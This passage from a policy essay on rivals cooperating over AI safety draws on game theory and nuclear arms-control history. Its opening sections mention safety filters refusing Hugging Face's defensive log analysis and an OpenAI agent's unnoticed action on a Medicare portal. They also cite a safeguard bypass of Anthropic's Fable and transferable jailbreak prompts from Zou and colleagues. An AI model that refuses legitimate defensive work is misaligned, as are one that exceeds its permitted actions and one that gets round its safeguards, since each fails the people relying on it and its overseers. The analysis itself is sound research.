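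Even when testers publish their results, other people may not be able to compare them. The dispute over Fable began when Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards that let them use it to identify software flaws. The US government treated this as grounds for an emergency order. Anthropic called it a minor finding and said that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The two sides had no agreed scale for scoring how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic later proposed developing one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

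If an American company and its own government can disagree this much about one result, an American and a Chinese institute that use different tests will find it even harder to agree. The case is good evidence that the lack of a common measure causes problems, but since everyone in the dispute was American, it is weak evidence that geopolitical division is why no common measure exists. Joint testing between national institutes is one remedy.

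Companies may also move work to places with looser rules. After Washington restricted chip sales to China, demand for the same chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres could rent computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the American rules did not clearly forbid this. This is solid evidence that computing moves when one country's rules leave a gap, but the companies were avoiding export controls rather than moving a dangerous experiment to escape a safety law.

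Looser rules abroad can weaken safety rules at home even if no company relocates. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, concerned about competitiveness, lobbied to soften the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models (general-purpose models that companies build other products on). In July David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. He was treating a rival's looser restrictions as a reason to drop one's own, although this is not evidence that anyone dropped a safeguard as a result.

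Sacks was responding to a case in which defenders could not use the models they needed. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July attack, it sent records of the intruder's commands to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the team used it to go through more than 17,000 log entries. Company filters caused this problem, not restrictions between countries, and OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions.

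The June order kept defenders out because of their nationality. About 200 organisations had been using an earlier Mythos model to search for weaknesses, and Anthropic said in April that it had found thousands, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June, but the company's foreign security partners were still waiting on 1 July. Foreign partners therefore had to search for flaws with weaker tools for longer than American ones did. This is the best-documented way division can weaken safety, but nobody has shown that an attacker benefited from the delay.

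### What division may be good for

The world is less closed than supporters of cooperation sometimes suggest. Researchers publish much of their safety work openly, so a team in Beijing can read a paper from Berkeley on the day it appears. Chinese developers also release the weights of strong models, which lets researchers anywhere study how they work. Hugging Face benefited from a Chinese model during an attack, without asking either government. Division therefore mainly affects unpublished information, such as incident reports, unrepaired flaws and the details of dangerous-capability tests. This is a small share of safety knowledge, but it includes much of what a government would want to know in an emergency.

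A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some control over it. Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.2 back from people who have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off for every user in the world. Some safety work also does not transfer to downloadable models. Anthropic trained a better filter for Fable after the June dispute, but that kind of filter does little for a model that users can download and run without it.

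A stronger reason to value separation is that separate systems may not fail together. Suppose any one AI system has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If both blocs rely on the same system, the chance that both suffer the failure is 10%. With two systems that fail independently, the chance that both fail drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%. Separation therefore helps when the damage stays where the failure happens, as when a fault in a bank's software freezes payments in one country. It makes things worse when one failure is enough to hurt everyone, as with an AI-designed pathogen or an agent that spreads through the internet.

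Now suppose that sharing safety research halves each system's chance of failure to 5%, while the systems stay separate. The chance that both fail falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one fails to just under 10%. The figures are invented, but if sharing research lowers the chance of failure without making the systems alike, the argument for diversity is a reason to build separate systems, not to do safety research separately.

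Real systems are also less independent than this. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found that prompts built to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on closed models from other companies too. They worked especially well on OpenAI's models, possibly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If Chinese developers trained models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, those models may share some of Claude's weaknesses.

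Governments could write different AI laws and still share research and incident reports. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to compare a single international body with a patchwork of smaller ones. A central body would have more political weight and duplicate less work, but it could be slow to adapt, and strict rules might keep important states from joining. In a patchwork, states can sometimes get round a blocked forum by moving to a friendlier one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. They advise monitoring whether the patchwork is organising itself or failing.

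There are some signs that countries' AI rules are converging without a treaty. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both single out AI systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more, and an American draft bill would use a similar threshold, according to GCSP. Regulators can use a common threshold to decide which models to examine, but their methods can still differ so much that their results for the same model can't be compared.

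Governments could also learn which rules work by trying different ones, but so far they have learned little. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that the UN panel found more than 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for governing AI, and that governments and others rarely test whether they work. Learning this way is slow even when someone measures the results, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

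Incident reporting would be a good place to start. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York's 72-hour rule takes effect in January 2027. Many companies will have to follow both, so officials could compare what each state learned, how early, and whether the shorter deadline produced useful warnings or just rushed reports.

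## When do rivals keep agreements with each other?

A government that promises to report AI accidents will eventually have one it would rather hide. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep such a promise. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied when states keep agreements without an outside enforcer, and much of their work starts from a simple game from game theory.

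### The arithmetic of cheating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat on it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R of 3. If both cheat, each gets P, which is 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, which is 5, and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both cheat and each gets 1 instead of 3.

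Repetition can change this. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. A state has a low δ if it is impatient or thinks the contest will end soon.

- Keeping the agreement for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).
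- Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With these payoffs, that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the rival responds in the next round. If the cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. For k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84.

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition. His time lag includes the time taken to respond to a violation as well as to discover it, because governments don't always act on what they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If a rival expects Washington to hesitate for a year after discovering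 a violation, it can add that year to k.

For AI, each round can reasonably be treated as a month. Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance each month that someone gains a decisive lead and the contest ends. Its δ then cannot exceed 0.9. If δ is 0.9, the government gains by cheating if it can stay hidden for seven months (0.9⁷ is 0.48), but not if it can stay hidden for only six (0.9⁶ is 0.53). OpenAI did not notice until August what its own agent had done to the Medicare portal in June, even though nobody there was trying to hide it from the company. A foreign intelligence service would find it harder to detect a secret training run.

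The formula also assumes that a cheat's payoff falls to 1 once the rival finds out, but with AI, the cheat might keep much of what it had gained. If its lead is still worth 2 per round after discovery, deterring a cheat that can stay hidden for four rounds requires a δ of about 0.90. If the lead is worth 3 or more, no amount of patience will deter cheating, because the cheat does at least as well under punishment as under the agreement. This is a serious problem for any limit on developing AI, but a much smaller one for accident warnings, since a government that hides an accident rarely gains a lasting advantage.

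### Few players, a long future and hard bargaining

In the 1980s the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane used repeated games to argue that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, where each side may leave the other's alone because it knows that attacking them would bring an attack on its own. Axelrod and Keohane thought cooperation was easiest among a few states that expect to deal with each other for a long time. If there are only two, each knows who cheated and can retaliate against that state alone, but among twenty, retaliation may also hurt states that kept their word. International institutions can help by arranging regular meetings and sharing information about who is complying.

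The United States and China host most of the largest AI computers, and agreements are easier to keep when so few players are involved. The two governments will also be dealing with each other for decades, which gives them a reason to keep their agreements. But that reason will carry little weight with officials who expect one side to win the AI competition within a few years.

Fearon objects that a long future also makes agreements harder to reach. Before states can enforce a deal, they have to choose one, and each prefers different terms. In his model, two states choose between two deals, worth x and y to the first state and 1 − x and 1 − y to the second. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, while going without an agreement costs the states c₁ and c₂ per year. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is:

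(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here r is the rate at which states discount the future, so a lower r means more patience. If x is 0.6, y is 0.4 and both costs are 0.5, states that discount the future by 10% a year take about 1.1 years on average to agree, while those that discount it by 2% a year take about 5.6 years. Patient states hold out longer because better terms will benefit them for longer.

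A permanent cap on AI development would be especially hard to negotiate because it could fix the ranking of the two countries for good. A two-year trial of incident reporting would be easier to agree on because much less is at stake, but each side would also have less to lose by breaking it near the end. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with recognizing the underlying tension, that parties want the shared benefits of a deal but also the best possible terms for themselves.

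Unequal power makes this worse. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement is less willing to accept terms that favour the other. In AI, that state is probably the United States, which has the lead. A country that expects to be stronger next year also can't credibly promise not to renegotiate the deal then, and both governments hope to be stronger.

### What inspectors learn

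The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that cooperation is easier when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state can then protect itself without looking like an attacker, and negotiators can limit only the offensive weapons. He thought cooperation was harder when attacking was easier than defending. AI tools that find software flaws blur the line between offence and defence.

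Arms control agreements are rare, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the other information that inspections reveal. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating immediately, but a visit to check for banned weapons may also show them how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let each side see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

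Their model makes both limits precise. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let G be what a cheat gains by succeeding, compared with what it would get if punished, and S what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. Leaving out the cost of arming itself, cheating does not pay if:

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λG/S

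The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the other side catches it. When G is five times S and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, inspectors must catch at least 44% of failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15% and nothing else changes, they must catch at least 71%. Faster technologies therefore need closer inspection, which reveals more secrets. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides can't make a deal.

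Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the efforts to disarm Iraq after 1991, arms talks between the world wars, and negotiations during the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Relying on work by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life, rather than to make Iran think he still had such weapons, which is the usual explanation. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents to plan coups. The most disputed sites were his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him and had concealed the weapons programmes. American officials saw the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

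The captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence that he saw the danger. The claim that the United States and Iraq would have avoided war without this trade-off is much less certain, because a government determined to remove Saddam could have found another reason.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in the open, so spies could usually find it without inspectors. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Inspection was possible, since the Allies had already used it in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to let inspectors see how few war supplies it had, because it feared that France would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the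 cupboard".

The naval case is less clear-cut than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and cite a historian who argues that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Spies could detect that a ship existed but were much worse at judging its exact size. The limits still held back spending on large warships for over a decade, so an agreement may survive cheating that is too small to change who would win a war.

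The three settings together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races in which the problem appeared, not how much of the arming the problem caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, but the same worry appears in the records of very different governments and periods, which is fairly strong evidence that it is common.

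### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes two features of a technology that can make agreements to limit it harder to verify. If inspectors can't tell military uses from civilian ones, they have to look more closely. If the armed forces and ordinary businesses use the technology almost everywhere, looking closely also exposes information unrelated to the agreement. Agreements can survive one of these difficulties, but Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which they fail when both are present.

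To test this, they classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from firearms to satellites. Several changed character over time, which produced 29 cases:

- Two cases had clearly military forms and few uses. States reached agreements on both.
- Sixteen had clearly military forms but were in wide use. States that limited them often relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go.
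- Six were hard to tell from civilian technology but had few uses, at least in the armed forces. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, for example of civilian nuclear plants.
- Five were both hard to tell apart and in wide use: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, from 1970, space technology. Only the biological weapons treaty emerged, and it had major problems with verification.

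Space technology is the most useful of these cases because its civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also wreck them. Washington and Moscow tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. American officials later wanted inspections but were unwilling to risk exposing their own secrets.

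In June 1979 the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were easier to identify, so the general decline in relations is a less convincing explanation. Because this comparison holds the two governments and the state of their relations fairly constant, it is better evidence than the count of 29 cases. That count depends on how Vaynman and Volpe classified each technology, and it includes only five failures or near-failures.

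Vaynman and Volpe expect the same problem to defeat controls on military AI. AI was not among the cases they studied, so they are extrapolating, but the resemblance is close. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might also plan them for an army, and an inspector would need to see its inner workings to find out which. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies rather than which ones they possess. That would remove much of the need for inspections, but states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. These limits also work better for visible acts, such as an attack on a power grid, than for a promise to involve a human in decisions inside a command centre.

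A broader ban can sometimes remove the need to tell military uses from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could easily have checked compliance, but no government would have given up its lorries. A cap on every large AI training run would have the same advantage and much the same drawback, because it would restrict civilian AI too.

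### Do states promise only what is easy?

Governments mostly comply with the treaties they sign, even with little enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of international law, found this encouraging. They argued that most violations come from unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, so advice and openness do more good than punishment.

Downs and colleagues reply that states may simply sign treaties that are easy to keep, much as a school orchestra can rehearse less and still make few mistakes by switching to simpler music. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model with two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of punishment supports a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%.

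The history of trade fits the argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Governments authorised retaliation only once under the older trade agreement, GATT. When they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, which approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. The treaty to protect the ozone layer seems to have required less of states than its reputation suggests, since most of the reduction in emissions came before they ratified it.

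Chayes and Chayes argued that openness can deter cheating without sanctions, because a violation brings less benefit if others are likely to discover it. This works when cheating depends on surprise, but is less convincing when the cheat can keep its gains after being discovered. The nuclear treaties of the late Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they required large cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties may be exceptions, but point out that the Soviet system was collapsing and the country might have cut its forces anyway.

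A shallow promise, one that requires little change in behavior, may also become more demanding over time. A developer's plans can change within months, and in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. If governments wrote today's testing periods into an agreement, they would have to change almost nothing at first. The agreement might be harder to keep a year later, when a rival was close behind and the temptation to shorten the tests was greater. Signing an agreement that only records existing plans is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, but keeping it after those plans would otherwise have changed is stronger evidence.

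### What if the rival gains more?

So far, each state has cared only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco and other realists (scholars who see power as the main concern of states) argued that a state also minds what its rival gains, because the rival can turn wealth or knowledge into military strength. Suppose a state subtracts a fraction w of its rival's payoff from its own. With the payoffs used above, the condition for keeping an agreement becomes:

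δ ≥ (2 + 3w)/(4 + w)

The threshold is the old 0.5 at w = 0, 0.78 at w = 0.5, and 1 at w = 1. Cooperation is impossible at w = 1 because every state gives the future at least slightly less weight than the present. Cooperation fails this way even between rivals who don't hate each other, if they believe that every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Some states also negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes advantage as one of three main aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that governments often pursue several at once. A treaty negotiated for advantage may last, since each side can think it has restrained the other where it matters most. But when governments seek advantage, each also has good reason to suspect the other's proposals.

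The objection to sharing safety knowledge is strongest when that knowledge also makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human ratings can improve both their behaviour and their performance (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Yet leaders sometimes help rivals when an accident would hurt everyone. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks reduced the risk of an accidental war, and explaining them did not reveal how to build a better bomb.

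Domestic politics also affects whether rivals reach agreements. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's newer book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. The theory's conditions therefore can't predict when an agreement will come, but they can help identify which agreements would survive a change in political mood.

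### How AI scores on the conditions

This section compares three kinds of agreement: an incident channel for warning each other of accidents, a rule that humans must take part in military decisions, and a cap on the models that either country may train. The incident channel meets the most conditions, mainly because a government gains so little by cheating. The cap would change behaviour most and is the hardest to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The scores are judgements, and the conditions are not equally important. If cheating brings a lead that the rival cannot undo, the agreement will not last, even if it scores well on the other conditions.

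| Condition | Warning of accidents | Limits on military use | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future outweighs the gain from cheating | Met: silence brings little lasting advantage | Partly met: the rivalry is long, but one war could end it | Not met if either side expects a decisive lead |
| The rival can detect and answer cheating quickly | Partly met: damage abroad may come to light, but accidents at home may not | Not met: outsiders can't see who made a decision | Partly met: large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
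| Few parties have to agree | Partly met: two governments can begin, but companies have the facts | Partly met: two can begin, but many armed forces use AI | Mostly met: two countries host most large machines |
| The parties can settle on terms | Mostly met: they mainly need a threshold for reporting | Partly met: they share a broad principle but no definitions | Not met: a cap could make the present ranking permanent |
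| Permitted and forbidden uses look different | Mostly met: a warning concerns an event, not its purpose | Not met: the same model can serve a business or an army | Partly met: a cap on all large models avoids the question, at a high civilian cost |
| Checking is safe for the inspected side | Partly met: a report can omit a model's weights but may reveal an unrepaired flaw | Not met: inspectors would see command systems | Partly met: counting chips reveals less than examining models |
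| Neither side gains much more than the other | Mostly met: both can repair the same flaw | Partly met: restraint costs more to the side that relies on AI | Not met: the leader and the follower want different limits |
| The promise changes behaviour | Partly met: governments would report accidents they prefer to hide | Unclear: commanders may already intend to keep humans involved | Met: developers would give up models they plan to train |

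## What did nuclear arms control achieve between enemies?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than four decades while each prepared to destroy the other. No other pair of enemies has tried so many kinds of agreement, so their record is the best available test of whether rivals can keep limits on a dangerous technology. Several agreements changed what the two sides built or did, but most of those that capped or banned missiles have since collapsed.

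### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

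Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Each plan left the other side exposed. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb research while the Americans still had a stockpile. Gromyko wanted the Americans to give up that stockpile with no means of learning whether the Soviet Union was building its own bombs. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

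A better timetable would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. The more basic obstacle was that only the United States had the bomb, so any freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

### Small agreements after a large scare

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw his missiles because the usual channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone, which gave leaders time to read and translate carefully. It needed no verification, since operators could check that it worked by sending test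 messages. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Washington used it to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, not towards the Soviet fleet nearby. Nobody can show that the message prevented a clash, but it dealt with the kind of misunderstanding the line was built to prevent.

Two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban all tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, mainly through radioactive debris. The treaty did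 much more for public health than for arms control. All three countries stopped testing in the open air, and people's exposure to fallout dropped sharply, but the two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. France and China did not sign, and they continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear, not to simulate attacks, to use agreed signals and to give warning of dangerous exercises. It did not limit the number of ships or what they carried. Each navy could see when the other broke the rules, and officers met every year to go through complaints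 in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the rules largely held in October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. The rules did not stop deliberate acts, however. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

All three agreements left the arsenals alone, and neither side had to show the other anything secret.

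### Stopping the bomb from spreading

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much more of the countries without nuclear weapons. They promised never to acquire any, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promised to help them with civilian nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Many complained that this was unfair, according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". The treaty was possible because Washington and Moscow, which agreed on little else, both wanted fewer nuclear powers.

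The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by auditing nuclear material. Each country declares what it holds, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to see whether any goes missing. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb, so even small losses matter. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they had been inspecting. The agency then drew up an agreement giving inspectors wider access, which many but not all states have accepted.

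In the first 50 years of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, only North Korea withdrew, and no country managed to build a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. This record may overstate the treaty's effect, because a country with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by signing. Downs and colleagues raised this problem about treaties in general.

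Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may already be less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in that likelihood and in other ways. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

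The matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it, so two countries may look alike in the data even though only one wants a bomb. Nuclear programmes are also secret and rare, and reclassifying a few of them can change a result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that an unobserved factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their finding.

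The treaty probably did hold some countries back, though the sixfold figure is too precise to rely on. The figure also reflects influences outside the treaty text. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified the treaty. Allies such as West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection. An AI agreement without similar pressure behind it might achieve much less.

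### Counting missiles from space

By 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. These two changes made the agreements of May 1972 possible. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. If neither side could protect its cities, neither had to keep adding missiles to be sure some would get through. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, and a joint commission met in private to discuss suspicious findings.

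*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that the Nixon administration wanted an advantage from the ABM talks as well as stability. The agreements did not depend on friendly relations, since Nixon signed them in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked.

Both sides kept to SALT I's freeze on launchers, but it did not cover warheads. They fitted several warheads to each missile, and by common outside estimates the Soviet stockpile grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 30,000 in 1980. The American total fell as the army retired old battlefield weapons, but the number of warheads on American long-range missiles rose. Both sides therefore kept the agreement while shifting their competition to weapons it did not limit. Warhead numbers might have grown even faster without SALT I, but there is no way to check.

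Satellites also detected a clear violation. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Detection worked well, but Moscow denied breaking the treaty until 1989, when it admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build larger missile defences.

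### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce military spending and tension, and American missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He also accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying.

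Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched them being destroyed and could return to former bases at short notice. Each country also kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories to examine what came out. A complete ban made verification easier, because a single missile would prove a violation and nobody had to keep a running total. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. This is the clearest case of enemies giving up weapons they had already built and letting each other watch.

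The right to inspect ran out in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which US intelligence had discovered. According to New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*, American officials raised the matter with senior Russians more than 30 times from 2013 and also used the treaty's commission for such disputes. This is one side's account, since the Forum is the website of Christopher Ford, who worked on the dispute as a US official. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Even without inspectors, it had detected what it believed was cheating, but it had no response that brought Russia back into compliance.

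### From New START to Shenzhen

Inspections continued under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged thousands of messages about where their missiles were. Inspectors could count the objects on the nose of a missile chosen at short notice, though covers hid the design of the warheads.

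The checking broke down before the treaty expired in February 2026. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia would still keep to the limits, but the United States could check this only with satellites and other intelligence. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. El Nuevo Día's *Trump, Xi y Putin mantienen inusuales conversaciones sobre riesgos nucleares* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each.

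Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, in one sentence of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration also repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first used these words in 1985, and five nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) likewise describes the outcome as an agreement to keep talking.

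Earlier talks give little reason for confidence. China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States had broken off similar talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In a small change this time, Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, although Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were asking for a cut of 2,000 American weapons. Xi also called for crisis communication mechanisms, according to the Associated Press's *Trump meets with Putin and Xi in China* (2026). If the dialogue produces anything soon, a communication link is more likely than a limit on warheads, since China could accept a link without freezing its arsenal at about an eighth the size of the American or Russian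 one.

### Why the Americans shared their locks

In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that stop a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why a state sometimes helps a rival secure its weapons in this way and sometimes refuses. Rivals share an interest in avoiding an accident whether or not one helps the other, so that interest can't fully explain the choice.

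Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the technology is. An official can describe the idea of a simple lock in a speech, as a Pentagon lawyer did in December 1962, and the rival's engineers can work out the rest. Sharing more advanced safety systems requires engineers from both sides to work side by side, because much of what they know is not written down. That contact may reveal how the warhead itself works. He argues that states take this risk only when scientists on both sides already trust each other.

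He compares four American decisions. The United States shared the basic idea of the locks with the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. In the 1990s it worked with Russia on more advanced warhead safety, after scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had got to know each other. It withheld such technology from China in the same decade and from Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security.

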